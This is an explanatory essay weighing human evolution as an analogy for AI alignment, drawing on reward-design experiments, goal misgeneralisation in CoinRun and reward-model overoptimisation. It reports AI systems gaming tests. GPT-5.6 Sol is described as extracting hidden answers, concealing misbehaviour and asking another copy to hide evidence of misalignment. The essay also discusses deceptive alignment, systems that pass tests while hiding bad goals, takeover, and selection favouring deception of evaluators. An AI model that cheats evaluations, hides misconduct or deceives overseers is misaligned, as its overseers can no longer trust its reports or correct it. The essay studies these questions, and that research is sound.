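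People already make choices like this one. Some couples use donated sperm or eggs to avoid passing on a serious inherited disease, even though the child will lack one parent's DNA. Other couples adopt. These choices fit what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

Other choices suggest people do value a genetic tie. Many couples pay for repeated IVF with their own eggs and sperm before they consider a donor. Mitochondrial donation is stronger evidence. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, and faults in that DNA can cause severe disease. Doctors can replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, and the child still gets more than 99% of its DNA from its parents. An ordinary donated egg would also avoid the disease and be technically simpler. Couples who choose mitochondrial donation therefore seem to care about the genetic tie, or about something that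 goes with it, such as family resemblance.

These decisions don't show how much people value their genes, because cost, the law and the difficulty of adopting also affect them. A better test would offer couples a choice between an embryo of their own with some risk of disease and a healthy donated embryo at the same price. Researchers could vary the risk to find the level at which couples switch. If most people didn't care about their genes, a very small risk would be enough to make them choose the donated embryo.

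### Heritable traits and molecules

The treatment that removes DNA may also test the wrong thing. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (peralice, 2026) argues that selection concerns heritable traits, not molecules. The word "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, whatever carries it. If selection favoured copies of the molecule itself, animals could easily fill their cells with spare genomes. They don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their DNA. On this view, parents who want children like themselves already want roughly what selection favours, so humans are at least partly aligned with it.

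A reply to Soares's post raises the related question of whether fitness has to involve genomes or could involve the same information in another form. Human evolution fits both descriptions of the goal, because the information has always come in DNA.

One commenter replying to peralice accepts the distinction between traits and molecules but doubts that it settles whether humans are aligned. People have far more babies than they would by chance and far fewer than they could, so the commenter thinks either "aligned" or "misaligned" could fit. Another reply is that people don't value copying their own traits for its own sake, because they care about many other things.

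Peralice also suggests that a stronger reproductive drive might have led to a smaller population today, because people would have put less effort into the other activities that produced industrial civilisation. A commenter objects that nobody could measure this. Peralice answers that selection could have made people more obsessed with babies or sex but didn't, so a stronger drive must have had drawbacks. That doesn't follow for the desire for children. Before contraception, this desire added few births, so selection would have done little to strengthen it even if a stronger desire had almost no drawbacks.

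The argument about traits is sound, and it seriously weakens the case based on children without DNA. But wanting children like oneself is still not the same as wanting fitness, because parents are selective about likeness. Tekofsky identifies strongly with her bloodline but doesn't regard her mediocre eyesight as part of it, though any gene variants behind it would spread through her children just as well as those behind traits she values. Parents may also care about sharing a language, a religion or a sense of humour with their children, and an adopted child can share all of these. A couple who want children like themselves may be perfectly happy with one child who takes after them both, although that child carries only half as many copies of their gene variants as the two of them do together.

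## Experiments with artificial agents trained on a known goal

People who argue about whether humans have failed in terms of fitness often disagree about what fitness is. Such disagreement is less likely in experiments with artificial agents, because a designer writes the underlying goal into a program before the agent starts to learn. Researchers can then measure how well the agent achieves that goal, compare it with other agents, and change the environment to see what it was pursuing.

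### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated organisms could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. In their artificial world, learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They ran one successful population far past the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

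Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that evolution in that simulation directly shaped the organisms' estimates of how promising a situation was. An animal normally learns such estimates from more basic rewards, and Singh and his colleagues wanted to know which basic rewards selection would favour. Their method has five steps:

1. The designer writes a fitness function, which gives a score to any life the agent might lead.
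2. The designer lists many possible reward functions, which give the agent a number at each moment of its life.
3. An agent with one of these reward functions starts in a randomly chosen version of the environment and learns to get as much reward as it can.
4. When its life ends, the program scores it with the fitness function, which played no part in the agent's learning.
5. The program repeats this in many environments, averages the scores, and does the same for every other reward function on the list.

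The best reward function is the one whose agents have the highest average fitness. The candidates include rewards that correspond directly to fitness, so the search would pick one of those if no other reward did better.

The first world is a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness is the number of time steps at which the agent isn't hungry, and a meal removes hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The food and water are in different corners in different versions of the world, so each agent has to learn the route during its life of 75,000 steps.

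Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, the best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, with a much larger positive reward for having eaten. The agent was therefore penalised for thirst itself, although water doesn't count towards fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. But the penalty had to be about the right size, because some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents didn't eat often enough.

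*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, has a more extreme case. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors and can't see it until they are on the same square. Each worm the bird eats adds 1 to its fitness, and another then appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans its moves with a model of the world learned from experience, but the model doesn't include which corridors the bird has just checked.

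The possible rewards combine a term for eating with a novelty term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, so the bird got stuck. The bird with the best reward had the same faulty model, but the novelty term in its reward kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

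A reward function affects how an agent behaves while it is still learning to get what the designer wants, and a limited agent may never get past that stage. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent with a long enough life, a stable environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best behaviour. They note that Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people.

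Rewards with a temporary influence can't always replace lasting ones. Engineers often add *shaping rewards*, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end, and whose influence fades as the agent learns. In another experiment, an agent lives for 20,000 steps and must open boxes to get food, but the boxes are empty for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant while a box was half open. The agent therefore spent the first 10,000 steps opening boxes for no gain in fitness, and it was ready when the food arrived. A shaping reward whose influence had faded by then would not have helped.

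These worlds are tiny, and the designers chose both their rules and the list of rewards. They even set the rate at which boxes close so that running between two boxes would work better than waiting at one. The results show that an agent rewarded for a proxy can achieve the goal better than one rewarded for the goal itself, but not how often this happens.

These experiments also leave out mismatch, because every agent lived in the kind of world for which the program had selected its reward. From the published weights, we can roughly calculate what would happen if the world changed. Suppose that worms reappeared in the same spot as soon as the bird ate them. A bird rewarded only for eating would stay there and eat nearly 10,000. The bird with the best reward would get 0.147 for each repeated meal, because an immediately repeated action has no novelty. A tour of all three corridors takes 16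 moves and would bring it about 0.93 per step, so it would keep touring and eat around 600 worms. That is more than it ate before, but only about 6% of what it could have eaten.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In these simulations the program selected each proxy because it raised fitness, but in an experiment with the video game CoinRun, agents picked up a proxy by accident. The game comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the agent gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

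In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on computer-generated game levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. During training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

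This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*. It is a form of *inner misalignment*, in which a trained system pursues something other than the goal it was trained on. The term doesn't cover an agent that falls into a pit because its skills fail in new conditions.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed set of responses without one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward and its path is more likely under the goal-directed explanation. Langosco and colleagues could calculate both likelihoods in a small grid world. An agent that went to its target's old location had a probability of more than 0.999 of being goal-directed. The probability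 was 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when they moved its starting point.

Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the coin in 59.13% of levels with the coin in a new place, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 points just by being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

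When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and randomising more levels helped further. At 2%, the incentive to pursue the coin was surprisingly small. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of the randomised levels, it loses only 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9%, of the reward available in training.

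*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found another remedy. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it. In the 2023 follow-up, a different learning method let an agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information, and it went back for coins it had passed. The CoinRun failure therefore has several known remedies, but the first two require a designer to suspect that the coin's position matters, and the third requires access to the new levels.

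A little variation in training doesn't always help so much. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in one corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Another of their games is closer to the human taste for sugar, because the proxy was a scarce means to the goal. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

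It is harder to say exactly what the CoinRun agent was pursuing, because its two parts had learned different proxies. The *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come, had learned to value the end wall. Its estimates were highest near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to them. The *actor*, which chose the agent's actions, had learned to go right, so when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

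The experiment therefore shows that the agent behaved as if its goal were to reach the end of the level. It doesn't show that the agent represented the end of the level as something it wanted, or that it searched for plans to get there, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim either.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the agents scored badly once the coin moved. In language model training, the reward itself is often a proxy. People compare some pairs of answers, and engineers use these comparisons to train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which can include bad answers if the reward model is wrong.

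Measuring how optimising a proxy affects real human preferences would take a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead let a large reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for people, and treated its scores as the true goal. They used its judgements on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, which served as proxies. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and measured how the true score changed.

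In the simpler of their two methods, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimisation. They measure how far this moves the answers away from the original ones by a distance, d, where

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

and log is the natural logarithm. The true score closely follows the curve

true score = d(α − βd)

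where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The average answer before optimisation scores 0. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The table shows the curve for invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, with the proxy score set equal to d for simplicity.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
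| 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The true score peaks when n is about 150. Beyond that, more optimisation makes the answers worse, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose this curve after looking at results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, their second method, the best fit was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. (It probably doesn't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

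Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model hardly did better than guessing. The true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original answers for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights, although a larger model might be expected to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers worked like stopping the training early in these experiments. It did not improve the true score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on the settings.

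Simple random error in the proxy can't explain why the true score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 1 point above the mean on the true score, and answers 4 points above will average 2 points above. The true gain is only half the proxy gain, but it never turns into a loss. The proxy's errors must therefore have some other pattern. Heavy optimisation may, for instance, produce strange answers that the reward model wasn't trained to score, much as the striped rod combined features that no real gull's bill has.

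The same approach still works with newer models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a judge with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and explains 97–99% of the variation in the results. However, both studies use a model in place of people. Human preferences are less consistent than a model's scores, so the peak could come earlier or later with real people.

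### Cheating by current language models

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It also happens after training, when a model is tested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

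METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends greatly on how METR scores these attempts.

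| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

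A capable current model can therefore score highly without doing the intended task. It may be repeating habits that earned rewards in training, or it may have taken the instructions to allow any method that passes the tests, so its behaviour doesn't establish that it wants high scores the way people want sweetness. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

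Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation when a model hides what it has done. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. But a model can learn to hide cheating because getting caught lowered its rewards, without caring about scores in any wider sense. METR mainly tested what the model could do, not its motives. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

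Researchers can learn more about the effects of reward hacking by controlling the training. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models began to do clearly worse on alignment tests around the time they learned to hack their rewards, while models that never learned to hack showed no such change. This comparison alone doesn't prove that hacking caused the worse results, since the models that learned to hack might have differed in some other way.

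In a second comparison, the researchers trained some models with *inoculation prompts*, which present hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models did about as well on the alignment tests as models that had never hacked. So the wider effect of a rewarded action seems to depend on the context in which a model learns it. Knowing which actions earned rewards isn't enough to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, just as a perfect record in CoinRun's training levels wasn't enough to tell whether an agent would pursue the coin.

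The researchers also tried to produce the same protection by training a model on artificial documents to teach it that hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but it still became misaligned when it learned to hack. A model's statements about what hacking means to it are therefore weak evidence of how hacking will change its behaviour, and asking a model whether it wants reward may be no more reliable.

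## What the comparison with evolution shows about training AI

People who use human evolution to draw conclusions about AI make two claims, and the second needs much more evidence than the first. The weak claim is that selecting or training for a goal may not produce an agent that wants that goal. The strong claim is that training very capable AI systems to want what their developers intend will therefore probably fail, perhaps disastrously.

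One clear case is enough to support the weak claim, that training can go wrong. People who knowingly pass up descendants are such a case, and so are the agents that ran past the coin. The strong claim is about how often training goes wrong, and a single case is poor evidence of that. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at first, then after one failure in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of failure in the next trial at two in three. But the rule applies only if both trials are of the same kind, and the dispute is mostly about whether evolving a species is the same kind of trial as training a network.

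### From illustration to forecast

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser strictly, as a system that searches among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good network weights. If the network it produces also searches, for instance by comparing plans, that network is a second optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

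Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making these two objectives match the *inner alignment problem*. The *outer alignment problem* is to make the training objective match what the programmers intended. They use evolution to illustrate the inner problem. Most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that selection has built in, but human brains also search for plans. This lets people do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, but it can also lead to very low fitness, as when people decide not to have children.

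This use of evolution supports only the weak claim. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues called it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also thought that very little was understood about when training produces a network that searches at all, and that it might be possible to prevent this.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses the comparison with evolution to make two predictions. He expects that an AI system will at some point master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without being bred for rocket engineering. He also predicts that the system's good behaviour will not carry over to new situations. He compares this to humans, who did not start eating for the sake of fitness once they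 could reason about it, and who invented condoms.

Soares explains why skills should carry over better than goals. Accurate thinking helps with almost every task, so many kinds of training reinforce it. The goals developers intend don't get the same broad reinforcement, because a capable system can pursue almost any goal. Better reasoning may even undo some trained habits. For example, a system that has learned to let its operators switch it off may stop allowing this if it works out that it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

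This asymmetry is convincing for a system that learns on its own, but less so while developers are still training the system, because they can correct behaviour they dislike. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate that followed, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One reason is that it's often easier to know what people want than to provide it. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision AI systems will have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

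Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) uses two substitutes as examples, birth control and the artificial sweetener sucralose. Someone who knew only that selection favoured leaving descendants could hardly have predicted either. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the link between what developers train an AI to do and what it ends up wanting will be complicated and hard to predict. In an example from the book's online material, an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, all of which accompany a red barn in training.

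The philosopher Will MacAskill summarised the book as arguing directly from evolution to the conclusion that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would have unpredictable and misaligned goals. Defenders of the book reply that evolution supports only the first premise, that training has unforeseen effects on a system's goals. The argument also requires that some of these effects are hard to detect, that some are hard to correct, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected at length or built other AIs. The book accepts that its warning would apply only to fools if all the complications appeared early and had easy solutions. The defenders' reading is fairer to the book, but it means that the comparison with evolution can't establish the conclusion about superintelligence without substantial further argument.

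### How much the analogy changes the odds

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog has estimated probabilities for a similar chain of steps. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists them in a critical reply. The table's second column gives the blogger's estimate of the chance that each step prevents disaster if the earlier steps haven't. The other two columns show what happens if the example of human evolution makes someone more pessimistic about training.

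| What could prevent disaster | Bentham's Bulldog | More pessimistic about ordinary training | More pessimistic about better methods too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such a system | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary training is enough | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| People see the danger and stop in time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The AI is unable to take over | 20% | 20% | 20% |
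| **Resulting chance of disaster** | **2.6%** | **7.8%** | **23%** |

Changing only the step to which evolution is most directly relevant triples the risk, but the risk stays below 10%. However, whatever made ordinary training fail would probably also make better methods harder to find, so the last column may be more realistic.

Harms objects to the whole procedure. If people give a middling probability to every step, they can make almost any outcome look unlikely by adding steps. The same habit can also produce alarming numbers. Someone who thinks a 99% chance of surviving AI is reasonable for each of the next hundred years ends up with a 63% chance of disaster. Harms notes that the list omits other routes to disaster, such as people using an obedient AI to build a biological weapon. These are good reasons not to take 2.6% literally, but they apply equally to a confident forecast of failure.

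### Why training might produce proxies

Training rewards behaviour, so it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. A network may end up with a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is easier to learn, as going right seems to have been in CoinRun. The proxy may also take less computation to pursue, since an agent with a simple drive, such as hunger, doesn't need time to work out how each action affects a distant goal.

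Learning can also stop too early. Once a network that pursues a proxy scores almost perfectly, the slope of the loss is close to zero, and gradient descent makes only tiny changes. Training then does little to replace the proxy, even if the intended goal would have scored slightly higher.

Hubinger and colleagues also raise the possibility that a network might understand the training objective and pursue it only as a means to some other end, such as keeping its developers from changing its goals. They call this *deceptive alignment*. No human ancestor had children in order to keep natural selection from changing human goals, so human history is no guide to how likely deceptive alignment is.

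The proxy may still be close to the intended goal. A varied enough training environment can make the goal simpler than the proxy, because the network would need a different proxy for each situation, while one goal would cover them all. A little variation was enough in CoinRun, but developers have to know which features of the environment to vary.

### Genomes and networks

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the comparison matches up the wrong things. Selection adjusts genomes, which help to build a brain with certain built-in rewards, and the brain then learns from those rewards for decades. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, so Pope thinks the closest human counterpart to training a network is the learning a person does in a lifetime.

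On this account, a woman who takes the pill acquired her wants by learning in a city, not on the savannah. Pope concludes that people today are new learners in a new environment, with much the same built-in rewards as their ancestors, rather than a system that was trained in one environment and then used in another.

If he is right, human evolution mostly illustrates a badly chosen reward. The reward is pleasure in sex and sweetness, the designer would have wanted fitness, and the gap between the two resembles the outer alignment problem more than the inner one. The simulated bird with a built-in taste for novelty would then be a better model of human evolution than the agent in CoinRun. Human evolution would also provide little evidence about whether a learner adopts the goals its rewards were meant to encourage.

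Lifetime learning isn't especially reassuring either. Someone who has never tried heroin can know that it is intensely rewarding and still firmly refuse it. Parents want their children to be well, and most would not accept a pill that gave them the same satisfaction while the children suffered. So people learn to want many things other than reward itself. That may be fortunate for them, but a developer who wanted a system to care about exactly what the reward measured would count it as a failure. In CoinRun, gradient descent adjusted the network directly, with no genome involved, and the network still learned to run to the right.

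Pope's argument therefore makes evolution a worse guide to how far an AI's goals will diverge, but it doesn't refute the weak claim. He also applies the argument to Soares's expectation of a sudden leap in ability. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection takes a single step. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, knowledge would have accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as selection could add it. AI developers don't discard billions of steps of learning for every step they keep, so Pope doesn't expect a similar leap.

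This is a good explanation of the human leap, but rapid progress in AI could have other causes. Pope mentions AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, though he expects the result to be less abrupt and easier to manage. Soares's worry about goals also doesn't depend entirely on speed. A system that gains new options gradually will still reach situations its training didn't cover, although its developers will have more time to notice.

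### Breeders and their animals

Natural selection didn't prepare organisms for contraception, but AI developers can prepare for situations that a system hasn't met yet. They are more like animal breeders than natural selection. Breeders chose the friendly animals and, without understanding the brain, turned wolves into dogs that many families trust with their children.

MacAskill lists several advantages that developers have over natural selection. They can observe a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour, and can partly inspect what happens inside it. They can shape an individual network in detail, whereas selection only filters random variants. They can also train a system not to seek power or copies of itself, while selection strongly favoured reproduction. He thinks the evolution analogy is useful for conveying that training doesn't automatically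 produce the intended goal in new conditions, but is a bad measure of how hard alignment is.

Breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also gave them trouble breathing, but the breeders could see this and could have stopped. The replies to MacAskill focus on problems that developers can't see or can't properly correct. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares on the 2022 essay, argues that developers' corrections often don't fix the underlying cause, so a model that behaves well in English may misbehave when the user switches to Portuguese.

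A more basic limit is that nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world to see whether it does. Developers could stage a false opportunity, but a capable system might recognise the test. They could increase its power gradually, but its behaviour with a little power may not predict its behaviour with a lot. Dog breeders don't have this problem, because their dogs can't take control from them.

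How much testing helps depends on whether badly aligned systems behave the same way in tests as elsewhere. Imagine 100 trained systems, half of them badly aligned. If tests expose 90% of the bad ones, 5 remain among 55 systems, or about 9%. If most of the bad ones behave well when tested, so that the tests expose only 10% of them, 45 remain among 95, or nearly half. (A developer who retrained the systems that failed, and kept going until they passed, might also produce more systems of the kind that the tests miss.)

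The breeding comparison is still the better one, because developers choose their data and correct mistakes. It gives good reason for optimism about faults that show up in testing and can be fixed before they do much harm. The strong claim depends on faults that testing misses and that do serious harm before they can be fixed, and we can't infer how common those will be in AI from the breeding of wolves or the evolution of early humans.

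### Whether the system has the concept

Human ancestors couldn't have wanted inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing before developers begin to reward them for good behaviour, so by then they can already represent honesty, helpfulness and the wishes of the person they are answering. Gradient descent can then strengthen the influence of those representations. A genome can't easily do the same, because each brain has to learn its ideas afresh. This is one of the best reasons to expect training to do better than selection did.

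A common reply is that early humans did have the concept of grandchildren. Someone who wanted as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have come close to maximising fitness, yet selection didn't give people that desire. This shows that having a concept of something is not enough to make an agent pursue it. But the example is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because it is hard for genes to specify a desire in terms of a learned idea, such as that of a grandchild, and gradient descent doesn't have that difficulty.

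Soares instead replies that people have now learned about fitness and it has made almost no difference to what they want. Clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to give up enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. He expects an AI to be equally uninterested in replacing its own goals once it understands what its developers wanted. That is plausible if the goals form before the understanding does. In language models, much of the understanding comes first, so the human case is a poor guide to how that understanding will affect the goals that training produces.

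Training can also lead a model to pursue a concept it has learned other than the intended goal, such as whatever the people rating its answers will approve of. Suppose raters prefer the honest answer in 95 comparisons out of 100 and a flattering falsehood in the other 5. A model that aims at honesty will match their choices 95% of the time, while one that aims at approval can match them every time. Training will then favour approval, even though the model had also learned the concept of honesty.

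Harms gives a harsher example of this, in which a model trained on slaveholders' ratings learns to argue for slavery. He considers Claude probably the most visibly well-behaved language model, and notes that it depended less on human ratings than many earlier models did. He adds that its developer, Anthropic, also used AI feedback based on written principles. This reduces the pressure to flatter a particular rater, but someone still has to get the principles right.

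### Direct evidence from trained models

Analogies were more useful when there were no capable AI systems to study. By 2026 there were many, and critics of the comparison think we should now give much more weight to observations of those systems than to inferences from early humans. Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind something in human evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, then evolution is no longer evidence about AI in that respect.

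The principle is sound, but the direct evidence is mixed. Bentham's Bulldog argued that existing models are nice and friendly, which suggests that ordinary training works. Harms gave as counterexamples Microsoft's early chatbot Sydney, Grok, and GPT-4o, which became sycophantic as a result of training on human approval. Bentham's Bulldog then conceded that the models had been not so much "nice" as lacking in the ability to act as agents. METR also found cheating in a more capable model, which is further evidence that models aren't reliably friendly. But the success of inoculation prompts suggests that developers can sometimes prevent bad behaviour from spreading.

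Harms goes further and says he would not believe today's language models were aligned even if they seemed to behave perfectly, because they are too weak to do much harm and human values are too complex. Soares took a similar position in 2022, when he said in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. He acknowledges that, inconveniently, people who are sceptical of his view may stay sceptical until it is too late.

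If cheating in a test is evidence that a model is misaligned, then not cheating when it had the same opportunity must be at least slight evidence that it isn't. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the model would have behaved differently if it had had more power or had known that nobody was watching.

Defenders of the analogy reply that evolution is just one example of a general point. In Bensinger's version, optimising hard for success tends to produce a mind with many separate drives, which balance in the training conditions but may not balance elsewhere. But if the point is general, researchers can test it on neural networks, which resemble future AI systems much more closely than early humans do. The evidence for the weak claim now comes mainly from experiments such as CoinRun and from the behaviour of language models, and it depends little on the comparison with evolution.

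Humans are the only known example of a general intelligence that went on to transform its own environment, and no researcher has tested a network in that position. The human case is therefore worth taking seriously as a warning, but it is a very weak basis for estimating a probability, because it is one example and evolution is a different kind of optimiser from those used to train networks.

### Selection among AI systems that design their successors

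Natural selection could also act on AI systems directly if they designed their own successors and people gave the more successful designs more computing power. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this process. In the model, each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people choose to give its descendants.

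Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but a program may design a successor very different from itself. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree, in which evolution only moves forward. Fitness need not rise in this model, because a program may design worse successors, which design even worse ones. As in Robson's gambles, growth multiplies across generations, so a lineage that grows steadily can overtake one whose growth is higher on average but erratic.

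Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest level the programs can reach if two conditions hold. One is that fitness has an upper limit. The other, which he calls *η-locking*, is that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, meaning one that can produce only further copies of itself. These copies preserve the fitness a lineage has already achieved, even if its other designs turn out badly.

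He then divides fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

Deception here means anything that makes human evaluators rate a program above its real usefulness, whether or not the program intends it. Suppose one program gets 8 units of computing power through capability and none through deception, while another gets 6 through capability and 3 through deception. If both copy themselves, the second grows 9/8 as fast in each generation. Starting from equal numbers, it will outnumber the first by about ten to one after 20 generations, although it is less useful. Harris shows that in the long run selection pushes both capability and deception to their maximum, because total fitness is highest when both are as high as possible.

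The most important assumption is that deception increases a program's share of computing power. Suppose instead that a deceptive program gains 3 units if it escapes detection and loses 10 if evaluators catch it. It then gains on average only if they catch it less than about 23% of the time. Better detection can therefore turn selection against deception in general, but selection will still favour any form of deception that evaluators usually miss.

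Harris also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently and that their contributions add up. If deceptive programs were worse at designing capable successors, selection might not maximise both. If capable programs were also more convincing liars, the two could rise together. The upper limit and η-locking matter for the proof that both qualities reach their maximum, but deception can spread without them, as long as deceptive programs receive more computing power and tend to design deceptive successors.

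The model leaves out a lot, as Harris acknowledges. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, combine their code or adapt their designs to what people do, and people keep control of the computing power throughout. Even where average fitness approaches its maximum, rare bad programs may remain, and one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Harris tentatively suggests giving out computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs would then no longer gain computing power by deceiving human evaluators, though he accepts that they could still exploit flaws in the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Objective tests also don't exist for some of what people most want from AI, such as honest advice.

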